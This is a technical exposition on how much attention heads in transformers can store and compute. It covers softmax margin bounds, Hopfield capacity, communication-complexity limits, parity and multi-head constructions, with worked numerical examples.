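Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves 1 on the top. On the bottom it leaves 1 plus l − 1 terms, each at most e^(−g). The weight is therefore at least

1 / (1 + (l − 1)e^(−g))

| Margin | Weight among 1,000 positions | Weight among 100,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 62% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% |

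Among 1,000 positions, doubling the margin from 5 to 10 raises the correct token's share of the attention from 13% to 96%. The margin needed grows slowly with the length of the text. To guarantee the correct token 90% of the attention, the head needs a margin of 9.1 for 1,000 positions and 13.7 for 100,000.

Adler uses this formula to calculate how wide a head must be. In the construction with random signatures of +1 and −1, interference can lower the correct score to ¾ · d_head and raise a wrong one to ¼ · d_head. The margin after scaling is then √d_head/2. Since the margin must grow with log l, the head dimension must grow with (log l)². Guaranteeing the correct position 90% of the attention takes about 330 dimensions for 1,000 positions and 750 for 100,000. In Adler's experiments, trained layers also needed a larger total key dimension with softmax than without it.

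Real heads work with 64 or 128 dimensions partly because wrong scores are usually lower than the maximum the guarantee assumes. Without interference from superposition, 64-dimensional signatures give the correct token a scaled score of 8, while the wrong scores vary by about 1 around zero. The correct token then gets about 64% of the attention among 1,000 positions, but only 1.8% among 100,000. With 128 dimensions, the figures are 98% and 33%.

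The (log l)² floor also assumes that query and key entries have a fixed typical size. Doubling every entry of the query doubles the margin without adding a dimension. If the weights can grow, a head dimension of order log l is enough, as in the earlier examples with random keys.

### Long texts and bounded scores

If all scores lie within a range Δ, the same formula shows that no position among l can get more than 1/(1 + (l − 1)e^(−Δ)) of the attention. For a range of 10, that limit is 96% among 1,000 positions, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the attention pattern approaches an even spread as the text grows, a process called dispersion.

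*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very long contexts to dispersion. One remedy it studies multiplies all scores by s · log N, where N is the size of the collection and s is a tuned constant. A margin of g becomes g · s · log N, so each wrong item has at most N^(−gs) times the weight of the correct one. Together, the wrong items have at most about N^(1−gs) times the correct item's weight, a bound that shrinks as N grows if gs is above 1. Another remedy keeps only a shortlist of the best-scoring documents, so the softmax includes fewer tokens.

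*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) reports favourable results from a different correction, which adapts the softmax's sharpness to the input. The researchers used it to fine-tune the language model Gemma 2B on algorithmic problems written as text. They stress that the method is ad hoc and is still subject to their theoretical limit.

How fast the multiplier must grow with the number of positions n depends on how many wrong scores lie close to the highest score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the wrong scores within each distance of the highest score and use this count to derive the multiplier at which attention begins to concentrate. Their framework explains why earlier analyses found different growth rates of √(log n), log n and (log n)².

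In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that the multiplier must grow as n^(2/(d−1)) for random keys on a sphere in a fixed number of dimensions d. On a circle this is n², the same growth as for the evenly spaced keys considered earlier. In 64 dimensions the exponent is only about 0.03. But the formula describes the limit of very many keys, and in 64 dimensions even a million random keys are too far apart for it to be accurate.

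### Linear attention and softmax attention

Comparing softmax with linear attention, which omits the exponential, shows how much the exponential contributes. In its simplest form, linear attention weights each value by the raw dot product of its key with the query. It therefore works like the linear memory for facts, except that the keys and values come from the current text, and every stored item adds some interference. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong and colleagues measure this as the squared length of the error divided by that of the correct term. For random keys and values, they get about N/d_head for linear attention. With softmax and the usual scaling, the ratio is about N/e^(2√d_head − 2). For a head dimension of 64, this gives:

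| Stored items | Error ratio, linear attention | Error ratio, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 0.08 |

Linear attention needs a head dimension proportional to N to keep the error small, while softmax needs one proportional to (log N)², the same growth as Adler's lower bound. The softmax figures are for keys of typical length, and the error is larger when the correct key is short.

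With 1,000 items and 64 dimensions, the wrong items together receive roughly a third of the attention. These errors are much smaller than that share might suggest, because the wrong items' values point in random directions and largely cancel. If the values shared a large component, that component would not cancel.

The exponential also removes the rank limit at the stage where the head combines values. It can be expanded as

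e^(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

The (q · k)² term in the exponential's power series is a dot product of two longer vectors, one made of products of pairs of entries in q and the other of the same products for k. With 64 dimensions, there are 2,080 distinct products of two entries and 45,760 of three. The table of exponentiated scores can therefore have a rank far above 64. Other nonlinear functions help much less. Zhong and colleagues calculate that replacing the exponential with a ReLU, which sets negative dot products to zero, only halves the error ratio of linear attention.

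*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) compares linear and softmax attention using 64-dimensional keys. Linear attention began to accumulate errors at about 60 stored pairs, close to the naive count. Softmax did better than every linear variant tested, but the model had difficulty converging fully in training above 500 pairs. The error formula doesn't predict this difficulty, so the cause may have been training rather than capacity.

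Softmax can't repair scores that a narrow head got wrong, so the nearest-neighbour limit that Amsel and colleagues proved still applies.

### Modern Hopfield networks and the exponential count

The claim that attention has exponential capacity comes from research on Hopfield networks, an older model of associative memory. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged copy of one, updates the copy repeatedly until it settles near the original. The classical version stores about 0.138 patterns per dimension if small errors are acceptable, or about nine patterns in 64 dimensions. Later versions gave more weight to strong matches. Raising each pattern's overlap with the copy to the nth power gives a capacity proportional to d^(n−1), where d is the number of dimensions. Using an exponential instead gives a capacity of 2^(d/2) patterns with entries of +1 and −1, or about 4 billion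 for d = 64. At that limit, the network can no longer correct any damage to a pattern.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) extended the exponential version to real-valued patterns. A single update of the network is softmax attention, with the stored patterns as keys and the damaged pattern as the query. The paper's bound on the retrieval error contains the same factor as the margin calculation, the number of wrong patterns times e^(−margin). If several patterns are close together, the network can settle on their average rather than on any one of them.

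"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves that a modern Hopfield network can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) random patterns, where p is the accepted chance of failure and c depends on the scale of the patterns, the sharpness of the softmax, p and d. In the paper's examples, with p = 0.001, the theorem guarantees only 7 patterns in 20 dimensions for one setting and about 11 in 75 dimensions for another.

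With the scale and sharpness of the 20-dimensional example, the formula guarantees about 1.7 million patterns in 64 dimensions. But each pattern's score with itself is then 567, compared with 8 for the ±1 signatures in a 64-dimensional head. The theorem guarantees nothing at scores of about 8, so the exponential count depends on large scores as well as on the head dimension.

The number of items that a query can separate within one context grows exponentially, but the weights don't store these items, which come from the text. The model keeps a key and a value for each one, which takes 128 numbers per token for a head of dimension 64. A million items take 128 million numbers, about 1,300 times as many as the head's query and key weights.

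The theorem also assumes that the query already resembles the right key. For "Japan" to attend to "Tokyo", the weights have to produce that resemblance. Softmax does not increase the number of arbitrary relations that fit in the bit budget.

### How many features it takes to imitate softmax

Linear attention can come closer to softmax if it first expands each query and key into a longer list of r features. The size of its memory then depends on r but not on the length of the text. *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) studies how large r must be for a simple comparison. Each token is a string of m bits, and the overlap of two tokens is the number of places where both have a 1. For each token, the layer must output the smallest overlap between that token and any token in the text, including itself.

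One feature is enough for two tokens, but for three tokens the required number grows exponentially with m. For m = 168, any solution of this type needs at least 32,768 features, whereas a softmax head does the same task with scores of dimension 168.

The proof compares three texts. Suppose the query x has an overlap of 0 with y and 3 with z:

| Text | Correct output for x |
|---|---|
| x, y, y | 0 |
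| x, z, z | 3 |
| x, y, z | 0 |

Before normalization, the weighted sum for the third text is exactly halfway between the sums for the other two, but the output must stay near 0 rather than rise towards 3. Opazo shows that y must therefore get more than twice the weight of z. Each further increase of 3 in the overlap requires another factor of two, so a query must give its best key exponentially more weight than a much worse one. The proof then uses exponentially many queries, each with its own best key. Their table of weights is close to a diagonal matrix, which has a high rank, and r must be at least that rank.

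The result assumes nonnegative weights and an output that is a linear function of what the head returns, plus a constant. If the decoder can be any function of exact real numbers, one feature is enough for texts of every length. For a fixed number of heads, Opazo proves a similar exponential bound on slightly longer texts.

In trained models, the smallest feature count that reached 90% accuracy rose from 8 to 16 to 64 across three task sizes, while softmax attention succeeded in every run. The number of bits and the length of the text increased together, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of either.

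### When queries never align closely with keys

The largest capacity figures assume that a query can point in almost the same direction as its key. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* considers the case where the cosine of the angle between a query and a key always lies between a and b. If R² is the length of the keys times the length of the queries, divided by √d_head, the scores span at most (b − a)R². The limit on attention weights for bounded scores then applies, so queries can separate at most on the order of e^((b−a)R²) groups of keys. The researchers construct keys and queries that nearly reach this number when the head dimension is much larger than log n and the range of cosines is not too wide. For wider ranges, a smaller exponent applies.

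The paper gives typical key and query lengths of 15 to 20 in heads of dimension 128, which makes R² about 20 to 35. With perfect alignment, the number of groups, e^(R²), would be at least 500 million. But measurements on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral suggest an exponent of about 0.6R², which gives between 160,000 and 1.3 billion groups.

Even the lower figure exceeds the length of most texts. These numbers are only rough estimates, because the theory leaves out factors that can be large at a head dimension of 128.

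The measurement may also understate what the heads can do. The researchers took a and b from the middle 99.8% of the cosines, after excluding the first token, which often absorbs much of the attention. In a text of 256,000 tokens, this leaves out an average of about 256 of the best-aligned keys per query, and a head that searches for a single token depends on such rare matches.

### Computing "A and B" before the head

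A head scores a key token with a linear function of that token's vector. For two features A and B, it can give a token with both a score of 2, a token with one a score of 1, and a token with neither a score of 0. A threshold of 1.5 then selects tokens with both features. But no linear function can score tokens with exactly one feature above both those with two and those with none, because the two features' effects add.

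An earlier MLP can let a head test whether exactly one of two features, A and B, is present by computing "A and B" as a new feature. If a and b are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are present. The head can then read a + b − 2 · (A and B), which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

One neuron per pair quickly becomes expensive, since 768 features have 294,528 pairs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give a cheaper design for what they call the universal AND, the task of computing every pair at once:

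1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are present.
3. To read "A and B", average the neurons that are connected to both.

Suppose 768 features each have their own direction, and an MLP has 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small. If each neuron connects to a tenth of the features, about 31 neurons connect to any two given features, A and B. When only A and B are present, all 31 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. When only A and an unrelated feature C are present, only those of the 31 that also connect to C are active, and the average is about 0.1. The layer can thus represent 96 pairs per neuron. But when A and fifteen features other than B are present, the average falsely rises to about 1.5, so the design works only when few features are active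 at once.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows no faster than (log m)⁸, where m is the number of features. For 768 features, (ln 768)⁸ is about 3.8 million, which is more neurons than a network with one for each pair of features would need, so the theorem is of little use for networks of this size.

The task also becomes harder when the input features are in superposition. In that case, up to logarithmic factors, the paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3), and one of its theorems gives √m for a suitable choice of feature directions.

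They also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes all the pairs readable, so a network may represent many combinations that it never learned to use. A trained network doesn't have to use their sparse design. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the same task.

### Universal keys

A model computes a token's key before it reads the later tokens that might search for it. In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob and colleagues propose "universal keys", which are not limited to the combinations of features that training has marked as useful. An MLP first computes all small logical combinations of the token's features, and the key contains a compressed copy of the result. A later query then selects one combination to test. With the same head weights, one token could look for earlier tokens with "feature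 1 and feature 4 but not feature 9", and the next could look for tokens with exactly one of features 2 and 8.

In the example with 3,072 neurons, suppose a random projection compresses the neurons' activity into a key of 64 numbers, and the query is a compressed copy of the readout for one pair. When a token has two features, compression adds an error of about 0.125 to the reading, so the query can select any of the 294,528 pairs. When a token has four features, it contains six pairs and the error grows to about 0.32. If one of the four features belongs to the selected pair, the false reading is already about 0.3 before compression, so many tests would fail.

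Selecting one of the 294,528 pairs takes about 18 bits, which the query supplies at run time. The head's weights don't have to store a list of pairs, so the number of bits they can hold doesn't limit how many tests are available. But the model must still produce the right query. If each of many query features should trigger its own arbitrary test, earlier layers have to store a list of which feature triggers which test, and this takes as many bits as any other list of relations. Vaintrob and colleagues leave this step out of their model.

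They expect real transformers to use universal keys to some extent. Their evidence is Sam Marks's observation that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrary features is present. A head could therefore read this information, but the observation doesn't show that any head does.

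## How much one head can select and combine in a single context

Even with universal keys, a head produces only one weighted average at each token, which in GPT-2 small is a vector of 64 numbers. A head can't do some tasks because this vector holds too few bits, a limit that a wider or more precise head can overcome. Other tasks are impossible because of how softmax forms the average, and more width or precision doesn't help.

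### A text divided between two people

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold part of a text. Both know the head's weights and the query of the token the head is updating. Bob wants to compute the head's output, and Alice wants to send him as little as possible.

In the example "Anna said she", suppose Alice holds "Anna said" and Bob holds "she". Before softmax divides by the total, the three tokens have weights 16.92, 2.03 and 1. Alice's weighted values sum to (16.92, 2.03) and her weights sum to 18.95. She sends Bob these three numbers. Bob's own token adds 1 to the total weight and nothing to the values, so he divides (16.92, 2.03) by 19.95 and gets the head's output, (0.85, 0.10). Alice would still need to send only three numbers if she held a thousand tokens.

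A head of dimension d_head needs a message of d_head + 1 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 1,040 bits for a GPT-2 head and 12,480 bits for a layer of 12. The layer can't solve any task that requires Bob to learn more than this about Alice's tokens. Adding MLPs doesn't change the argument. An MLP before the head processes each token separately, so Alice and Bob can each apply it to their own tokens, and Bob can apply a later MLP to the output. A second attention layer changes the argument because it amounts to a second round of messages, as *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) describes.

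Rounding makes the count less exact. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) have Alice send her average value and the logarithm of her total weight, each with three times the head's precision, so that Bob's result is accurate enough. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) construct, for every p, a version of the task of checking whether two strings are equal that a one-layer transformer can solve with p bits of precision but not with p − 1.

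### Averaging over a list of positions

The sparse average task tests how many tokens a head can select at once. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines it for a text of N positions. Each position i holds a vector zᵢ and a list of q positions, and the correct output at i is the average of the vectors at the listed positions. The lists are part of the input, so the same weights have to work for every possible list.

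For the lower bound, Alice and Bob each hold q bits and want to know whether there is any place where both have a 1. A classical theorem says that they must exchange at least q bits to be sure. They can turn this question into a sparse average over q pairs of positions. Alice's bits decide which position of each pair goes on the list, and Bob's bits decide the values. The first position of a pair has the value +1 if Bob's bit is 1 and −1 otherwise, while the second always has −1. With q = 4:

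| Pair | Alice's bit | Position on the list | Bob's bit | Value at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | second | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | first | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | second | 0 | −1 |

The average is −0.5. It would be −1 if there were no place where both have a 1, and each such place raises it by 2/q. A head that computes the average to within 1/(2q) therefore answers the question. Here Alice holds the list, so she sends Bob the query, key and value of the position that holds it, and he computes the rest. This takes a number of bits proportional to the head dimension times the precision p, so

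d_head · p ≥ c · q

for some constant c. At a fixed precision, the head dimension must grow in proportion to q. The theorem covers one head in one layer, with any MLPs before and after it.

Sanford and colleagues also prove that a head dimension of order d′ + q log N is enough, where d′ is the length of the vectors to average. Each position gets a random key of positive and negative signs. Every list then has a query that scores 1 with each listed key and at most ½ with every other key. Multiplying the query by about 2 log(4N), or a little more for higher accuracy, makes softmax divide nearly all the attention equally among the q listed positions. For long lists, this construction needs a much smaller dimension than the general one by Likhosherstov and colleagues, whose dimension grows with the square of the number of targets.

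The construction relies on the MLP before the head to turn each list into the right query. Sanford and colleagues let the MLP use a lookup table, which would need about 6 × 10³⁴ entries for lists of 16 positions in a text of 1,024. A trained network would need a more compact rule. In a small experiment with 20 positions and lists of three, the researchers found that a trained head attended to the listed positions.

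The lower bound doesn't rule out any value of q for a GPT-2 head that uses 16 bits per number. The head's query, key and value together hold about 3,000 bits, while q can be at most 511 in a text of 1,024 positions because the proof needs at least 2q + 1 positions.

Geometry sets a stricter limit when each key depends only on its position. By Radon's theorem, any 66 points in 64 dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions spanned by each group's points) overlap. The smaller group has at most 33 points. No query can score all of that group above all of the other, because a point in the overlap would need two different scores. So a head of dimension 64 can't select every list of 33 positions from a long text, whatever its precision. It can select every list of 32 using the earlier construction, which needs two dimensions per target, although the margins may be tiny.

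### Tasks with two steps

Function composition asks for the result of two lookups in a row. A prompt might list the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, and then ask for the profession of John's mother. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that one layer of H heads can't answer all such questions if

H · (d_head + 1) · p < n log₂ n

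The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down an arbitrary table of n professions. The layer has to summarise the whole table because it computes its attention from the token "John" to the professions before it has identified John's mother. If its message has only half the necessary bits, the layer gives the wrong answer to at least one in six random questions.

With 12 heads of dimension 64 at 16 bits, the theorem begins to apply at about 1,220 people, which means a prompt of more than 2,400 facts, far more than GPT-2 can read at once. Even with a single head, it begins to apply only at 145 people and 290 facts. The bound shows how the required size grows, but it does not explain errors on short prompts. The theorem covers only one layer, though Peng and colleagues suspect that the weakness extends to models with several layers.

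An induction head's task, reporting the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, also takes two steps. Sanford and colleagues (2024) prove that for a single layer to do this on a text of n tokens, the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision must grow at least in proportion to n. In their proof, Alice holds every second token. Bob holds the tokens in between and marks one of Alice's tokens by putting a question mark before it. The text ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the marked token. Alice doesn't know which token Bob marked, so her message has to describe all of hers.

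In a full-length GPT-2 text, Alice's tokens can hold about 8,000 bits. One head's message has only about 3,100 bits, even at triple precision, so a single head in a single layer can't do the task for arbitrary tokens. This bit count doesn't rule out a single layer of 12 heads. Two layers with one head each can do the task at any length n, with a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with log n.

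*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) applies the same kind of argument to graphs of size N. A single layer whose precision grows only with log N needs its width multiplied by its number of heads to be of order N/log N to decide whether a graph is connected, find a shortest path or detect a cycle.

Comparing pairs with triples shows where a single layer starts to need this much capacity. Suppose each token is a whole number, and the head must decide for each one whether adding some token in the text gives a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues (2023) solve this with one head of dimension 3. The query represents its number as an angle on a circle, and the key represents its number as a negative angle, so the score is highest when the two numbers sum to a multiple of M. As with the evenly spaced keys considered earlier, the head has to multiply its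 scores by a factor of order M².

If the model must find two numbers that, added to a given number, make a multiple of M, then the number of heads times the dimension times the precision must be at least of order N/log log N. A head scores one pair of tokens at a time, and a pair isn't enough to determine whether a suitable third number exists. The task is easier when all three numbers must lie within K positions of each other. A single head with a dimension of order K log N can then collect all the nearby numbers as a sparse average, with each number in its own coordinate, and the MLP can check the triples.

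### Parity: a limit on the number of heads

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Computing it takes only one bit of communication, since Alice can send Bob the parity of her own bits. But it is hard for attention heads alone. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that one layer of k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with unlimited width and precision.

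The model has one attention layer and no MLP. It reads the bits, followed by a query token that is the same for every input. The answer is 1 if a weighted sum of the coordinates of the layer's output at the query token is above a threshold.

Take one head and two bits, x₁ and x₂. Each token has a weight before normalization, and this weight and the token's value depend only on its own bit. The head's output is a fraction, with the sum of the weighted values on top and the sum of the weights below. The lower part is always positive, so after subtracting the threshold, one can multiply by it without changing the sign. What remains has the form

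F(x₁, x₂) = A + B(x₁) + C(x₂)

where A is a constant that includes the query token's contribution. To compute parity, F must be positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero or negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But

F(0, 1) + F(1, 0) = 2A + B(0) + B(1) + C(0) + C(1) = F(0, 0) + F(1, 1)

The left side would have to be positive while the right side is not, so no choice of weights works. The calculation does not depend on the length of the vectors or the number of digits.

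The general proof for k heads and k + 1 bits has the same three steps:

1. Clear the denominators. The layer's output is now a sum of k fractions. Multiplying by all k denominators keeps its sign and leaves a sum of products with k factors each.
2. Find the missing bit. After expansion, each factor depends on at most one bit, so each product depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits.
3. Take the alternating sum. Add up F over all inputs, with a plus sign when the parity is 1 and a minus sign when it is 0. For each product, the inputs form pairs that differ only in a bit on which the product does not depend. The product has the same value for both inputs but opposite signs, so every pair cancels and the total is zero. A layer that computed parity correctly would make the total positive.

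To show that k heads are enough for k bits, Rajaraman and colleagues let each head count the ones. For two bits, the first head gives a 0 the weight ½ and a 1 the weight 1½. If c is the number of ones, the total weight is c + 1. The second head uses weights of 1 and 2, for a total of c + 2. With suitable values, the heads return 3.75/(c + 1) and −8.75/(c + 2), apart from constants that together add 1:

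| Ones | First head | Second head | Sum, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −2.188 | 0.063 |

The sum is negative only when there is exactly one 1, so its sign gives the parity.

These differences shrink quickly with more heads. By the same formula, a layer of 12 heads can compute the parity of 12 bits. But for some inputs, contributions of more than 20 million must cancel to leave about one billionth, and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is not accurate enough for that. Other weights might do better, but the theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist.

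Heads need little width, however. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if k heads can compute a yes-or-no function of a string of bits at all, they can do so with token vectors of length 2k + 1. They also prove a limit on how much precision the heads need, though this limit grows exponentially with the size of the task.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in nearly the same model, one head can compute a function of bits if and only if the function compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them.

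They also show that a function that depends only on the number of ones needs exactly as many heads as the number of times its answer changes as that count rises from zero to n. For "more than half of the bits are ones", the answer changes once, so one head is enough for a string of any length. For "exactly one bit is a one", it changes twice, so two heads are needed. Parity changes n times and needs n heads.

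Viswanathan and colleagues took up the question because of a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A linear classifier could barely read parity from the output of any one of the model's heads, but could read it almost perfectly from all the heads together.

### Choosing between two names

The same obstruction appears in a task that looks much more like ordinary language processing. In endpoint selection, the input is two names, a selector that is 1 or 2, and a fixed query token. The model must output the first or the second name, as the selector indicates. With two names in either order, there are four cases:

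| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, 1 | Anna |
| Anna, Ben, 2 | Ben |
| Ben, Anna, 1 | Ben |
| Ben, Anna, 2 | Anna |

The answer is the parity of two bits (the order of the names and the selector), and each token depends on only one of them. By the argument for two-bit parity, one head of any width and precision must fail. Hsu and Xu (2026) report in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* that two heads are enough, with a small fixed dimension and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of names. They also point out that the limit disappears if the model answers at the selector token. The query there depends on the selector, so the head can attend to the first or the second position, whereas the query at the fixed token is the same in all four cases.

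One head can solve the task if the names have a fixed order and every pair follows it, so that "Anna, Ben" occurs but "Ben, Anna" doesn't. The selector then only has to favour the earlier or the later name in that order. If all pairs occur in both orders, this method gets both selectors right for half the pairs and one of the two right for the rest, so it is 75% accurate. Papernotes' *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one*, a summary of the paper that introduced the task, reports that trained one-head models reached at best about 65% to 72%, while most two-head models reached 100%. With an MLP added, one-head models did as well as two-head models.

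Rajaraman and colleagues extend the lower bound to longer chains of lookups. In the m-hop induction task, the model finds the token after the previous copy of the current token, then repeats the search from there, m times in all. They encode the parity of k + 1 bits as a task with k + 1 hops, so a single attention layer without an MLP needs at least one head per hop. The true number may be much higher, since the known constructions use exponentially many heads.

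A head also has difficulty when one output must serve two purposes. Hsu and Xu consider a head that reads a list of whole numbers up to M, where one linear classifier must read the smallest number from the output and another the largest. Either task alone takes a dimension of about 8 ln M, and two heads can do both. With a single head, the dimension times the number of bits per coordinate must grow at least as fast as √M if the list is long enough. This is because one set of attention weights can't favour both small and large numbers, so the value vectors must compensate. The bound is weak for moderate M. At M = 10,000 it is only about 100 bits, fewer than the vectors already use for the smallest number alone.

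### Most functions need very many heads

Parity is one of the easier functions in this model. There are 2^(2ⁿ) different yes-or-no functions of n bits, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all of them need on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads in a single layer. Their proof uses a counting argument similar to the one for stored relations. However wide a head is, its effect on the answer depends on only 4n + 2 numbers: a weight and a value for each possible bit at each position, and one of each for the query token. Each answer is the sign of a polynomial in these numbers. Warren's theorem, which also limited the relations that weights of unlimited precision can encode, therefore implies that k heads can compute at most about 2^(k·n²) different functions, up to a constant in the exponent.

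The constants in Warren's theorem imply that almost all functions of 20 bits need more than 700 heads. GPT-2 small has 144 in total. For any function of n bits, 2ⁿ heads are enough, with one head for each subset of the bits to test whether they are all ones. As with stored relations, the large number applies to arbitrary functions, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether any natural family of functions needs exponentially many heads.

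### What the read-out changes

The limits on the number of heads all assume that a linear rule converts the output into the answer. Hsu and Xu instead use a polynomial of degree D and find that computing n-bit parity requires D times the number of heads to be at least n. They also prove that this is enough, so 12 heads with a quadratic rule can compute the parity of 24 bits.

In most transformers, an MLP follows the heads and can act as a much more flexible read-out. A single head that gives every bit the same weight returns the proportion of ones, and an MLP can learn to alternate between 0 and 1 as this proportion rises. One head is then enough to compute the parity of n bits, as long as the precision is high enough to distinguish n + 1 proportions. An MLP after the layer can't overcome the communication bounds, because it receives only what the heads pass on.

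## Why several narrow heads can hold more than one wide head

Parity and endpoint selection need several heads because they combine information from several tokens. Adler argues that several heads also help with a much simpler task, where each item should attend to exactly one other item. For a fixed total key dimension, Adler's layer can encode more of these relations when many narrow heads divide them than when one wide head holds them all.

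### Recovering items from compressed vectors

The construction extends the random signatures described earlier, where an item's key is its own signature and its query is its target's signature. This was simple when each item had its own coordinate in the residual stream, but with more items than dimensions, the head must first recover an item's identity from a compressed vector.

To do so, the head takes the dot product of the vector with the vector of every item on its list. The result is 1 for the right item and typically about 1/√d_model, positive or negative, for each of the others. The head then adds up the items' signatures, each weighted by that item's dot product. Both steps are linear, so they fit into a single W_Q and a single W_K.

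The query is therefore the right signature plus a small amount of every other signature on the list, which Adler calls leakage. If the list has B items, the squared length of the leakage is about B/d_model times that of a signature. The key has leakage of the same size. In the score, the two leakages multiply and cause an error which, for the worst of all pairs among m items, is of order

(B / d_model) · √(d_head · log m)

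A correct pair scores d_head, and this error must stay below a fixed fraction of that score. The head dimension must therefore be at least of order (B/d_model)² · log m.

A single head has to handle all m items, so B equals m and the head needs a width of order (m/d_model)² · log m. Adler instead divides the items among m/d_model heads, with d_model items each. Each head then needs a width of only order log m, for a total of order (m/d_model) · log m. This total is smaller by a factor of m/d_model and brings the layer within a constant factor of the counting bound.

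With 6,144 items in a model of width 768, m/d_model is 8. Leakage makes every query and key three times as long as a signature in a single head, but only about 1.4 times as long when eight heads hold 768 items each.

The method also works when items have several targets. Adler sorts the arrows into groups of at most d_model arrows, with no two arrows in a group sharing a source or a target, and gives each group its own head. With m′ arrows, and at most Δ arrows into or out of any item, this takes about m′/d_model + Δ heads. The item vectors don't have to be random directions, as long as leakage within each group stays small. For sparse vectors of zeros and ones, the groups must be smaller by a factor of log m, and the total key dimension grows by the same factor.

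### Why the layer must not add up the scores

The advantage depends on how the layer combines its heads. In the simpler of Adler's two models, a pair counts as related if its score is above the threshold in at least one head. If the layer added the heads' scores instead, dividing them into heads would make no difference. For two heads,

q₁ · k₁ + q₂ · k₂ = (q₁, q₂) · (k₁, k₂)

Adding the scores of two heads gives the score of one wider head, whose queries and keys are the two heads' queries and keys joined end to end. Combining heads this way would add the errors of the other heads to the score of the one head that holds the relation.

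Softmax also keeps the heads separate, because each head normalizes its own attention before the layer adds the heads together. Heads that don't hold a relation spread their attention roughly evenly, so with h heads and ℓ items in the context, they add about (h − 1)/ℓ to the total for every pair. Adler's proof for softmax therefore requires a context with many more items than the layer has heads. Softmax also requires each head to have a width of order (log m)², which reduces the saving from m/d_model to (m/d_model)/log m.

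Adler points to a matching contrast in GPT-2 training runs by Zhong and colleagues. At a fixed model width, using fewer heads, even just one, improved a version of attention without softmax but made standard attention worse.

### What trained layers achieve

To test the theory, Adler trained the query and key weights and the threshold by gradient descent, keeping the random item vectors fixed. Each task was a random permutation of 64 to 512 items, in models of width 16, 32 or 64. The layer processed 16 items at a time, and about half of them had their target in the context. For each size, Adler tried 1 to 64 heads and several total key dimensions, with ten random seeds for each setting.

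The measure was the smallest D_K with an average F1 score of at least 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of true relations that the layer finds and the share of its reported relations that are true. Scores rose sharply within a narrow range of D_K, and the threshold was close to

D_K = 1.19 · m log m / d_model

with an R² of 0.944, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Leaving out three settings at width 16, where the model is too narrow for the theory's assumptions, changed the factor to 0.97 and raised R² to 0.992.

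The best layers had many narrow heads, with head dimensions from 5 to 24 and a median of 11. The number of heads grew roughly linearly with m/d_model. A single head often failed at every head dimension Adler tried, for example with 256 items in a model of width 32 and 512 items in a model of width 64.

Increasing the context length from 16 to 32 items barely changed the threshold. When items had several targets, the threshold scaled with the number of relations rather than the number of items. For 128 items with up to 16 targets each, in a model of width 32, D_K was about 0.46 · (m′/d_model) · log₂ m.

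Several heads kept their advantage when Adler added softmax, and also when the layer had to return a vector attached to the target instead of reporting the relation. With 64 items in a model of width 16, a single head's error stayed high however large D_K became, while four or more heads reduced the error sharply. At width 32, a single head was competitive and sometimes beat 16 very narrow heads, but four or eight heads still reached the lowest errors.

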